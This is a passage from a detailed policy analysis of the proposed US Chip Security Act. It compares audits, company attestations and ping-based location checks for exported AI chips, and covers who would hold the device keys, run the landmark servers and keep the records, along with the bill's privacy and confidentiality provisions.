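The method is also only as reliable as the protection of the device key, and it works only on chips that are running and connected. A chip in a crate cannot reply, and neither can one in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. A missing reply may therefore be due to smuggling, a power cut or a firewall.

A ping also can't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a critique from May 2025, gives the example of a processor in a Singapore server. An American firm might be using it to provide cloud services in the region, or a middleman linked to China might be using it to train AI models. The timing would be the same in both cases. The objection is right, but it applies to every kind of location check, including audits, unless the inspector also asks for customer records.

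### What audits and attestations can show

In an audit, an inspector visits the site and compares the serial numbers on the racks with a list. Unlike a ping, this can confirm the chips' exact address, and it works for chips that are offline or lack a device key. The inspector can also check things other than location, such as who runs the site.

However, audits are expensive and give no information between visits. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to track sensitive parts. Employees watched the production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This approach was costly and open to abuse, and it could not handle millions of chips.

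The word "periodic" in the bill's first item may weaken audits further. Rehman objects that it does not require random or short-notice visits, so a company that knew the date could move chips around before the auditors arrived. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving with little warning. Commerce could still require surprise visits under this wording. The item also covers "inventories", which could mean a count by the data centre's own staff.

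To make a company attestation, a company must keep continuous and secure control of its chips, from operation to disposal, and state that it can account for them all. This option suits an American cloud provider that owns and runs its data centres abroad. The provider would have a strong motive to tell the truth, since the June amendment would make a violation of the section a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. It also knows things that no landmark server can detect, including who its customers are.

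Everyone else, including foreign governments, has to take the attestation on trust, because it provides no measurement they could repeat or site they could visit.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

The most thorough comparison so far comes from CSET, whose researchers published it in September 2026. They sorted the ways of checking a chip's location into five categories:

- physical inspections;
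- mail-in inspections, where the owner sends hardware to the inspector;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools, meaning software with which an owner keeps track of its equipment;
- geolocation mechanisms.

Geolocation mechanisms come in three main types, Feldgoise told Tavenner. GPS-based mechanisms use satellites, topology-based ones estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to, and ping-based ones estimate it from how long a signal takes to travel.

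CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, an outsider should be able to confirm the result, the result should place the chip closely enough, a dishonest owner should have trouble faking it, and the checker should be able to repeat the check many times. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

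The researchers then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two qualifying methods, inspections and pings. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. A plausible reason is that inspectors have to make more visits as the number of data centres grows, whereas a landmark server can test one more chip for almost nothing.

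The ten million scenarios are all runs of one model. They show that the ranking does not depend on any particular guess about prices or smuggling rates within the ranges CSET considered. A simulation cannot show how well device keys would withstand a determined attacker, and CSET warned that ping-based checks have serious limitations. It recommends a ping-based system with physical inspections to follow up leads. This makes sense because pings can test a great many chips cheaply, and inspectors, who cannot visit every site, can then explain particular cases that the pings leave unresolved.

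CSET would at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, so that industry could develop and test solutions. After a trial period, BIS could mandate the best approach or leave the choice open. The Chip Security Act takes a similar approach but would accept weaker checks, including company attestations, which are not among CSET's five categories. The closest category is inventory management tools, which CSET found inadequate. Commerce could still hold attestations to a high standard, because the main requirement in the June text is "reliable verification", but the definition lists them as a mechanism without requiring any independent check.

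### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates new, untested and potentially infeasible. These are separate complaints, and the evidence on them differs.

Location checks seemed feasible from the start. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. He was a particle physicist before entering politics and has designed several chips. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary supporting the Act from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that a delay-based check had run on Nvidia H100s in a demonstration by May 2026. Such a demonstration shows that the method works on real chips, but not that it would work on a million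 of them.

Foster later went further, summing up the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private as "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays a second exchange from the same MIT Technology Review story. In October the magazine asked Nvidia whether its Fleet Intelligence software could help prevent smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly but sent a statement calling the known diversion "insignificant", a "drop in the bucket" next to the computing power that China already had.

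That statement is about whether smuggling matters. It is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's tally of public allegations, which is not negligible even after a heavy discount for unproven cases.

About six weeks later, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. The stated purpose was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion", according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Operators will have to use the tool to prove where their chips are, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. This was better evidence that location checks are feasible than any of Nvidia's critics had supplied. The announcement came a few days before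 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify at a Senate hearing on export controls.

Fleet Intelligence began as a monitoring tool for customers and now combines telemetry, the status data that servers send out as they run, with communications latency, the kind of delay a ping measures. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia uses the two to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, and that the system covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that the system can confirm the identity and location of equipment for BIS audits, and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

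Delay-based checks have now been tested, but only on a small scale. The test covers a hundred thousand chips, about half a percent of Epoch AI's worldwide count, and only operators willing to deal openly with Nvidia. A company set up to smuggle chips would not volunteer for monitoring, and the hard part of enforcement is noticing the chips that never enrol.

The requirement also applies only to Nvidia's customers, while the Act would cover any designer's chips that fall under the same export control codes. AMD and smaller firms may have more work to do. Fleet Intelligence also might not count as ping-based verification under the Act, depending on details such as how each chip proves its identity and whose servers measure the delay. Even if it doesn't, Commerce could accept the tool under the fourth item.

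Tech Policy Press argued that tracking at scale would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation, neither of which existed. Nvidia can supply much of the infrastructure, but its announcement does not resolve the need for cooperation. Landmark servers give useful limits on a chip's location only when they are fairly close to it, so some will have to be in or near the countries that host the data centres. Host governments could make that easy or difficult, which gives them some bargaining power over how the system works.

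Every version of the bill since May 2025 limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment. If ping-based checks did not work, Commerce could not require them and would have to rely on audits and attestations. Had the bill passed in the summer of 2025, a company could have argued that no large ping-based system existed. That argument would be weaker if the bill passed in December 2026, because Fleet Intelligence will be in service by then.

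Passage has become somewhat more likely. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, for the first time backed including in the defence bill a group of bills to restrict advanced chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Under the June text, Commerce would first assess the possible mechanisms and their costs, consulting industry and outside experts. It would have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations and a year to issue the final rule. If the President signed the defence bill in late December, the report to Congress would be due around July 2027. A partner government that wanted a particular method, or a role in running it, would have to make its case before then.

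### Different checks for different regions and buyers

The U.S. House amendment of 28 June would let the Secretary require mechanisms that differ "by geographical region and by party" on three grounds: national security interests, foreign policy objectives, and the Secretary's assessment of the risk of diversion. It does not define "party", which presumably covers both exporters and buyers.

Commerce could use the clause to accept attestations from an American cloud company in Ireland, require ping-based checks from a new operator in Malaysia, and send auditors to a government data centre in the Gulf that is not connected to the internet. Varying the checks in this way would be a sensible use of limited money. BIS already treats buyers differently. For example, its November 2026 rule includes an exemption for American-headquartered buyers.

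Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement is similarly limited and applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. According to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

According to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, the sponsors argue that without location checks, BIS has to either impose broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept that smugglers will divert many of them.

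Because foreign policy is one of the clause's stated grounds, Commerce could set up a lighter or better-suited check for a friendly country as part of a wider agreement with that country. The clause does not mention sharing the results.

The clause that lets the Secretary of Commerce vary the location checks allows joint operation with other governments, but on paper makes it neither easier nor harder. Commerce could adopt a common method with the European Union for chips on EU territory. But only the Secretary can vary the checks, and a partner that had helped build a common system would have no protection if a later Secretary changed it. European governments would probably want a separate agreement limiting how Washington could use the clause.

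A right for one side to vary the checks "by party" is close to the opposite of what an agreement between rivals would need. China would not accept a system in which the American government could decide each year which companies faced pings and which could send a letter. Commerce may vary the mechanisms but does not have to, so the clause does not rule out mutual verification, though it would not be useful in such an agreement.

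### How the methods fare on the five conditions

The three named methods differ widely on the conditions for joint use.

| Condition | On-site audits | Company attestations | Ping-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checking | Possible, if the host admits another government's inspectors | Not possible | Possible, if the chip answers that government's server and the keys are sound |
| Reciprocity | Works on any maker's chips | Designed for American companies and others the Secretary trusts | Needs device keys and suitable firmware on both sides' chips |
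| Limited disclosure | Weak, since inspectors see the site | Strong | Fairly strong: identity and a distance limit |
| Shared control | Each government can keep its own inspectors | None | Depends on who controls the servers and firmware |
| Room for other claims | Good | Possible, but on trust | Possible if the chip can sign other statements |

Audits are the best of the three methods for governments that distrust each other. They need no cooperation from the chip's designer, so an American team could count Huawei chips and a Chinese team could count Nvidia ones. Neither side can switch audits off remotely. However, foreign inspectors inside a data centre would see much more than the location of some chips, and many governments would refuse to let them in. The audit clause does not rule out joint use at any of the three levels, because it does not specify the auditors' nationality or employer.

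Attestations work for allied use and little else. A Malaysian official who trusts BIS might accept a certificate that BIS had accepted. Under joint operation, each government would want to see the evidence behind the certificate. Between rivals the method fails, since the American government would be offering China the word of an American company. The June text is slightly more permissive than the July draft because the Secretary could treat a foreign entity as reliable, but the Secretary would still make that judgement alone.

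Ping-based checks could serve all three levels, but their value at each level depends on decisions that the definition leaves to Commerce. If a chip responds only to servers approved by the US government, partner governments depend on American results. If it responds to any server that follows a published protocol, a Malaysian or European agency could take its own measurement. The bill's phrase "a trusted landmark server" doesn't specify who must trust the server, so the text would allow either design.

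The fourth item, which covers other mechanisms or combinations that the Secretary accepts, is the broadest on the list. A monitoring device that two governments built together could qualify, and so could a joint inspection team working alongside landmark servers. Whatever else the partners wanted from it, any such scheme would have to show, to the Secretary's satisfaction, that chips had not illegally gone to a destination of concern.

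Commerce's choice of method would also affect which features exported chips have. Audits and attestations do not depend on what the chip can do, so after years of exports under those methods, partner governments could end up with chips that cannot respond to a landmark server. Chips sold under a ping-based rule would have device keys and the firmware to use them. The June text would not require Commerce to mandate physical changes to hardware, so ping-based checks would depend on keys that designers had already built in.

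## Who holds the keys, runs the servers and keeps the records

A ping-based check involves four jobs, and a different party could do each one:

- create the device key and certify that it belongs to a genuine chip;
- run the landmark server that times the reply;
- decide whether a result counts as evidence that the chip is where it should be;
- keep the record of where each chip is and who uses it.

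Holding the keys, running the servers and keeping the records are separate roles, and referring to a single "key holder" obscures most of what other governments would want to negotiate. A partner government could read the whole record without having any say over the servers, or run a server without being able to tell a genuine device key from a false one.

### How a device key identifies a chip

A device key is a pair of numbers, a private key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone can have. When a landmark server sends a random number, the chip combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching private key made the signature, but cannot work out the private key.

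The signature proves only that whoever replied has a particular private key. It doesn't show that the key is in an Nvidia H100 and not in a laptop. For that, the server needs a certificate, which is a second signed statement, normally from the chip's maker:

reply = signature by the chip's private key on the server's random number

certificate = signature by the maker's private key on "this public key belongs to chip 4711"

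The server already knows the maker's public key, so it can check both.

A ping locates the private key, so it locates the chip only if the key cannot leave the chip. A smuggler who wants to fake a chip's location has to get the key out of that chip. The maker could fake the location without touching the chip, by generating a new pair of keys on an ordinary computer, signing a certificate stating that they belong to chip 4711, and putting the computer in a data centre in Malaysia. The computer would reply promptly from Malaysia while the real chip 4711 ran in Shenzhen, and every landmark server would accept the replies. The maker could also cancel the certificate of a chip that had not been moved, which would make the chip look as if it had gone missing.

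BIS can reasonably assume that Nvidia will not confirm false chip locations for smugglers, since that would put its business at risk. A Chinese official has more reason to worry, because Washington could order an American company to confirm false locations.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment in the Supermicro case, which alleges that the defendants staged non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial numbers to stand in for equipment already on its way to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Requiring a signed reply would have exposed the replicas, because a non-working server cannot sign anything, but it would not expose a working computer with a false certificate.

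Nvidia already does some of this work for its own chips. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, points out in Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its chips already contain the necessary key. The company also runs a Remote Attestation Service, which checks signed statements from its chips about their firmware and whether they are in a mode that shields customers' data. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips over mobile phone networks, notes that this service does not report a chip's location. Still, a scheme that had to start within a year would almost certainly use the keys and certificates Nvidia has already issued.

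*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying each chip without a stored key, using a hardware fingerprint that comes from small physical differences between chips of the same model. In principle, a customs office could take the fingerprints as the chips arrived and would then not need the maker's certificate. The power to vouch for a false chip would pass from the maker to whoever took the fingerprints and kept the list.

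### What "trusted" leaves unsaid

No version of the Chip Security Act, from the May 2025 bill to the June 2026 amendment, mentions device keys or covers who creates or certifies them, who can cancel a certificate, or what happens if a key leaks.

The draft substitute of July 2025 added the phrase "trusted, landmark server". The August draft kept it, and the June 2026 text dropped only the comma. No version defines "trusted", which could refer to at least three relationships.

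In some designs the chip times its messages with servers and works out its own position, so it has to trust those servers. Scott Best of the chip security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that the owner of a private data centre could defeat this by setting up impostors of Google's servers, so that a chip calculates it is 5 milliseconds from Google when it is actually far away. The chip can guard against this by authenticating each server, in which case whoever writes the firmware chooses which servers the chip accepts.

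If the server does the timing, a smuggler gains nothing from impostor servers, but the regulator has to trust the server's operator not to alter the readings. The chip's owner and the government of the country where the chip is located would want to know that the operator collects only the delay and the chip's identity, and that it will not falsely report chips missing.

Companies would probably run the landmark servers. IAPS notes that landmarks typically belong to cloud providers or large telecommunications firms, and Transformer reports that IAPS has estimated a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new ones. IAPS's 2024 paper put the cost of setting up a software-only scheme and maintaining it for several years at under $1 million, so cost need not stop another government from running its own servers.

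Vendors have begun to offer the service. GeoComply, which sells location checks, describes servers "controlled by trusted entities and hosted in friendly jurisdictions" in its paper *The Chip Security Act* (2026). This description is evidence of what the company hopes to sell, and it leaves the same question open as the bill does, since a jurisdiction friendly to Washington may not be friendly to Beijing. GeoComply also proposes that the servers regularly ping one another, which would reveal whether somebody had moved a server but not whether an operator had changed the results after the measurement.

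The wording leaves all three levels of joint use open. Commerce could trust a server run by the European Union or by an international body, or trust only its own, without breaching any version of the Act.

### What the Commerce Secretary may do

The texts are much clearer about the Secretary of Commerce. Every version since May 2025 would let the Secretary verify the ownership and location of exported chips "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate" and keep a record that includes each chip's location and current end user. The drafters left these two powers almost unchanged while rewriting most of the bill.

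The first power is broad enough for the Secretary to have BIS run landmark servers, pay a contractor to run them, rely on Nvidia's results or accept a certificate from the Malaysian government. It would also cover a joint check by American and European officials. The Secretary would not have to do any of this, because the verb is "may".

The Secretary also decides whether a result counts. Under the U.S. House amendment of June 2026, the Secretary judges whether an attesting company really controls its chips, whether an unlisted mechanism gives "significant confidence", and how long an owner may take to verify or repair a mechanism that has failed. These judgements matter because officials could interpret the same measurements differently. If 50 chips in a data centre stopped replying for two weeks, one official might treat that as a cut cable and another as a theft. According to *5G CATS*,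 landmark schemes and Nvidia's telemetry report only whether a chip is inside or outside its authorised region, leaving the exporter, a regulator or inspectors to act on the report.

This arrangement works well enough for allies, since a partner can accept American decisions and still benefit from them. Joint operation is still possible, but a partner would have to rely on the Secretary being willing to adopt a joint finding. Between rivals, the American decision would be only one side's opinion.

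The CAIS Action Fund reads the proposal differently. It says companies would control the whole verification process and would notify the government only after confirming that someone had diverted a chip. Commerce could set the scheme up that way, which would reassure buyers who worry about American surveillance, but the texts do not guarantee it. The Secretary could verify locations directly, and the report contemplated in the June amendment would be due when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, much earlier than a confirmed diversion.

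Commerce may lack the staff to do much more than supervise. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the House committee's text would require the equivalent of 10 extra full-time employees at BIS, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports. Their listed tasks do not include running a worldwide network of servers.

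### The record of chips

BIS has no record today of which chips are in each data centre. It holds licence applications and export filings, which give quantities and buyers. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these add up what exporters have shipped over time and do not show what is in a building now. If a data centre received 3,000 chips in 2024, sold 1,000 to a neighbour in 2025 and scrapped 100 that had failed, the filings would still add up to 3,000. BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. BIS does require them from Data Center Validated End Users, the approved operators of certain data centres, which must also report twice a year.

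In 2024, IAPS outlined a central registry that could record each chip's unique identifier, the company that bought it, and the place or country where it is installed. The Act's record would add the current end user. That entry would be more useful to investigators than the others, because a chip can change hands without moving, but it would also be harder to keep up to date.

The drafters seem to have been unsure what record they wanted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), the August draft, still contains a bracketed note: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Beside it are suggestions that the record cover each export or transfer, or each licence or application. Either would have produced transaction records much like those BIS already has. The June 2026 text instead calls for a record of the chips, and gives examples of the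 information companies might have to supply for it.

Rehman objects that the record is optional, and argues that it could later help to verify a treaty. It probably could, because an inventory is far easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct after years of resale. But a treaty partner would need some way to confirm that the list was complete. A reader raised this problem with *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft scheme for checking AI computing between rival states. The reader objected that the scheme needed at least mutually trusted chip tracking, and would fail if a government and its companies colluded to build secret data centres. The author agreed, and called the solutions more political than technological.

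The American government would compile the record from American companies' reports, so China would have no reason to accept it as proof of anything. The record could be quite helpful to an ally that wants to know which chips have entered its territory, and the clause does not rule out that use. No version of the clause specifies whether Commerce may share the record with other governments, and limits on its use depend on the confidentiality rules that apply to BIS.

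### Who has to report, and who may attest

The duties on companies changed more than the Secretary's powers did.

| | May 2025 bill | July and August 2025 drafts | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report a problem | Holders of a licence or other authorisation | The same | Whoever Commerce names, if it imposes the duty |
| What triggers a report | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or shows signs of tampering | The same | Failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, or evidence of tampering |
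| Who must supply information for the record, if asked | Holders of a licence or other authorisation | The same | Anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer |
| Who may attest | Not covered | Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries | The same, and any entity the Secretary judges reliable |

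The duty to supply information had a serious gap in 2025. Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore generally needed no licence in practice, so many of the companies most likely to know where the chips had gone would have had no duty to tell BIS. The House committee had closed this gap in its text by March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office found that the text would impose a mandate on companies that need no licence but help to produce, sell or transfer advanced AI chips. The office expected these companies to have the information readily available, and the cost to stay below the $214 million a year at which Congress treats such a mandate as expensive.

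A longer list of companies would help BIS follow a chip through several sales. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under present law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their products, unless they know that the reseller plans to divert them. US export rules also bind foreign resellers, but BIS would have trouble getting their records. The same researchers think tracing chips that belong to a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between the US government and the foreign one. Malaysia, for example, can compel a Malaysian reseller to open its books, which BIS cannot easily do.

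The reporting requirement became weaker in later versions. Under the May 2025 text, Commerce would have had to require reports. The committee's March 2026 text, as Rehman quotes it, still called for a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement. By late June, the text said only that the rule "may include" one. The June text also leaves Commerce to decide who would have to report, after asking for public comments.

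The June text comes close to addressing keys where it lets Commerce demand "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms" for its record. Commerce could plausibly use this phrase to obtain Nvidia's list of public keys and their serial numbers, which would let BIS check signatures without going through the company. No version expressly forbids a demand for private keys, but it would be much harder to justify, since the record doesn't need them and a copy in Washington would let American officials sign on behalf of a chip in someone else's data centre.

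The 2026 wording also allows "an entity determined by the Secretary to be reliable" to attest, but still requires the Secretary to find that an American-headquartered company or its subsidiaries have continuous and secure control of the chips. On a strict reading, a foreign firm could attest only to chips that an American company controls, such as those in a data centre that it helps to manage. On a looser reading, the condition applies only when the attester is American, so a Malaysian cloud company could vouch for its own servers. Commerce would have to choose between these readings. The text also doesn't define "entity", so a friendly government's regulator might qualify on the looser reading, which would be the nearest thing in any of the drafts to a formal role for a partner state.

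### A Malaysian data centre under three arrangements

Suppose a company in the Malaysian state of Johor runs a data centre with 4,000 Nvidia chips and quietly sells 500 of them to a buyer in China. Those 500 chips stop replying to the landmark server in Singapore. How much Malaysian officials could learn depends partly on who does the checking.

If the manufacturer runs the scheme, Nvidia certifies the keys, times the replies and decides what to do when chips don't reply. Its Fleet Intelligence programme is already close to this. If chips in Malaysia stopped replying, Nvidia might accept the company's explanation that they were down for maintenance, or it might alert BIS. The Malaysian government would learn of the problem only if Nvidia or BIS told it. It could send inspectors to count the racks under its own law, but it would need a reason to go, and it could check the count only against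 the company's own paperwork. It could not see the reply times or tell whether Nvidia's list of chips at the site was complete.

If Commerce runs the scheme, BIS or its contractor times the replies, and the Secretary's record contains the site and its user. Malaysia would be dealing with another government, which can make promises about sharing information that a company cannot. It could ask for notice whenever chips on its territory fail a check, and its officials could confirm that any landmark server in Malaysia was where BIS said it was. But the readings and the list of chips would still be in Washington. If BIS reported 500 chips missing and the company blamed a network fault, Malaysia could find out who was right only by visiting the site. BIS would still be relying on Nvidia's assurance that each key belonged to a real chip.

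With an independent operator, the US and Malaysian governments could receive the same readings at the same time, under a contract both had signed. Malaysia could also add its own server to the network and compare results. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry out their checks, but BIS would have to accredit the auditor, and no accreditation scheme exists yet. An operator that only BIS could appoint or dismiss would not be very independent from Malaysia's point of view. Even with an independent operator, the keys would depend on Nvidia's certificates.

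Malaysia also has some leverage that doesn't depend on any of these arrangements. According to IAPS, delay-based checks let a chip's owner make verifiable claims about where the chip is, but do not allow invasive, unilateral monitoring. Because the owner in Johor is subject to Malaysian law, the government could order it to pass messages from a Malaysian server to its chips and return the signed replies. Malaysia could then time the replies itself, whoever ran the main scheme, unless the firmware answered only servers on an approved list. For a partner that wants to check results itself, whether the firmware has that restriction may matter more than who operates the scheme.

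### Which jobs partners could take over later

Running the landmark servers would be the easiest job to share once the system is in place, since governments can add new servers at any time. But chips that respond only to servers on an approved list would need a firmware update first.

The record is also technically easy to share. Commerce could copy it for partners or give them access to the entries for their own territory. But a partner could not tell from a copy whether the original was accurate, so a government that expected to rely on the record would do better to collect its own data from the start and compare the two.

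Who decides what counts is a legal question, not an engineering one. The United States and the European Union could agree to accept the findings of a joint panel, and the June text seems flexible enough for the Secretary to carry that out. But a later Secretary could undo the arrangement unless an international agreement or an amendment to the Act prevented it.

Device keys are the hard case. A partner could certify them itself without changing any hardware. Its inspectors could visit a data centre, have each chip sign a number in front of them, record the public key and issue their own certificate. The partner would then not need Nvidia's certificates to know which keys it had seen in which machines. But the inspectors could never establish whether the maker had kept a copy of the private key when it was created, and a maker with a copy could respond in the chip's place from anywhere.

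Designers can include a feature that lets a chip's maker hand over control of its security. Infineon, a German chip company, puts a key into its security chips at the factory. According to Erik Wood, who directs its product security, a manufacturer that buys one can get a certificate token online that lets it take over the root of trust, on which the rest of the chip's security depends, and load new keys. A similar feature could let an AI chip's maker hand over control to a group of governments, although they would still have to trust the maker's design.

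They could also watch the keys being made. Wood told Semiconductor Engineering that in 2020 Infineon looked at embedding location tracking by doing final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms, and found that this would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. That increase was prohibitive for a cheap part, but a similar one would be negligible for an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and even a much larger one might be acceptable.

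None of this would help with chips already in use, which would keep the keys their maker gave them until their owners replaced the chips. Scher and Thiergart see one advantage in features that require new chips, because so few companies can make these chips that governments could ensure every one had the required feature. A retrofit, by contrast, works only on chips that somebody can find.

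## What the proposals say about privacy and security

The operator of a landmark server can learn more from a chip's replies than how far away the chip is. If 4,000 device keys reply from one network address with almost the same delay, somebody has a cluster of about 4,000 chips there. If half of them stop replying every weekend, the operator also learns something about how the owner uses them. The Chip Security Act had one sentence about privacy in May 2025. Its sponsors added more over the following year, but much of what they added concerns how Commerce should plan and consult.

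### What a check could reveal

| Information | How a check could reveal it | Who would get it first |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The reply time, or the address an inspector visits | Server operator or auditor |
| Owner | Device keys matched with sales records | Chip maker or BIS |
| Size of a cluster | The number of keys that reply from one site | Server operator or auditor |
| Usage patterns | Gaps in replies, or telemetry such as power draw | Server operator or monitoring service |

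Usage data may be especially sensitive for an AI company. If a site's power draw stays near its maximum for two months and then drops sharply, a rival could guess that a training run has ended. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that confirming a chip is within a 50-mile radius intrudes much less than the monitoring data centre operators already do. It notes that operators track each chip's power and temperature with tools Nvidia promotes, and that power patterns could reveal training schedules.

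The comparison is fair for a simple ping but less reassuring for Fleet Intelligence, which combines delay measurements with telemetry. If Commerce accepted that tool as a chip security mechanism, usage data would become part of the check. A company may be willing to share such data with its supplier but not with a foreign government.

The 50-mile figure assumes that a landmark server is close by. Fifty miles is 80 km, and a signal in fibre makes the round trip in 0.8 milliseconds. With a single server, an operator could reach that precision only if the cables were direct and the chip replied almost instantly. Adding servers makes the check more precise and more revealing. No version of the Act limits how precise a check may be.

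### The confidentiality clauses

The U.S. Senate bill of May 2025 would have required the Secretary of Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" when implementing secondary chip security mechanisms. H.R. 3447, which Huizenga introduced a week later, contained the same sentence. Neither bill had any other privacy protection.

Secondary mechanisms were measures that Commerce could add to the location check. Commerce would have had a year to study them and up to two more years to impose any it chose. The location check was due within 180 days, and the confidentiality sentence did not apply to it.

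The July 2025 draft substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), replaced this with a duty to prioritise "mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk", so Commerce would have had to consider attackers as well as leaks. The House draft of August 2025 kept the duty almost unchanged. The House amendment of 28 June 2026 applies it earlier, while Commerce is assessing and developing requirements, but the duty still covers only later enhancements.

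For the first round of checks, the June text would require Commerce to consult experts in privacy, cybersecurity and other fields, and to use their advice to align the mechanisms with best practice. Commerce would also have to ask the public how companies should share information securely. It could meet these requirements and still choose a check that collects a lot of data.

### Countries with their own data laws

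The June amendment would also require Commerce, when it proposes regulations, to explain how they can apply in countries with data privacy laws or data-localization laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country. Commerce would have to be flexible where those laws call for it. None of the 2025 versions has a similar clause.

Suppose a host country requires operators to keep records about its data centres on servers within its borders. If a BIS contractor in Singapore timed the replies and stored the results there, the data centre's owner might break local law by taking part. Under the June clause, Commerce could let a local operator do the timing, keep the measurements in the country and send BIS only a pass or a fail for each chip. A partner government might appoint or audit that operator.

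The clause supports allied use by making the checks easier for a host country to accept, and it provides some basis in the text for joint operation. But the duty applies only to the proposed regulations, so Commerce could drop the flexibility from the final rule. Commerce would also decide what a foreign law requires, without having to consult the government that passed it.

### The confidentiality rule in export control law

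The amendment of 28 June, unlike a version dated 17 June, applies section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, the confidentiality rule that already protects BIS's licensing files. The rule requires the government to withhold from the public information from licence applications, reporting requirements, investigations and other export control work. It also exempts this information from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Secretary can still release information after deciding that disclosure is in the national interest.

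The exemption from public records requests is the strongest privacy protection in the text, because it would cover both the location check and later enhancements. A competitor could not use a records request to find out how many chips a company has in Johor. The exemption would also cover information that the government obtains or supplies under an international agreement, which would help countries run the checks jointly. For example, a European regulator could share its measurements without the US government publishing them.

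The rule restricts publication much more than it restricts use inside the government. Federal agencies can exchange licensing and enforcement information with each other, and congressional committees can ask for it.

Senate leaders also planned to put the Act in their version of the defence bill through a package of changes called a manager's amendment, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Negotiators could still keep, replace or drop the House language on privacy before enactment.

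### What the texts leave out

No version of the Act limits the purposes for which Commerce may use location data. For example, if BIS learned from routine checks that a company in the Gulf had doubled its stock of chips in six months, nothing in the Act would stop it from sharing that with trade negotiators, who might find it useful.

The proposals set no retention period. The Secretary could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and old entries would show how a company had grown and where it had moved its equipment. That history would stay sensitive long after the chips were scrapped.

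No clause covers sharing results with other governments, so section 1761(h) would set the limits. It mainly restricts disclosure to the public and probably would not stop BIS from telling Malaysian officials in confidence about chips missing in Malaysia. It also would not clearly stop BIS from telling Singapore about them. A host government would probably want a right to see data about its own territory and a say in who else sees it. It would have to negotiate for both.

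The proposals give a chip's owner no right to see or correct the chip's entry in the record, or to be told about a failed check. The closest protection is the June provision that any reporting rule must allow reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism. If a new firewall in Johor blocked the chip's replies, the exporter might report the failure to BIS, and the owner might learn of it only when its next order stalled. The owner would have difficulty challenging the decision in court, because the June text applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export control work from most of the federal statute on agency procedure and court review.

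Commerce could write rules on any of these points into its regulations. A later Secretary could then rewrite them.

### Kill switches and geofencing

A kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely. Geofencing disables or slows a chip that leaves a permitted area. A location check only reports, so the chip keeps running whatever the result.

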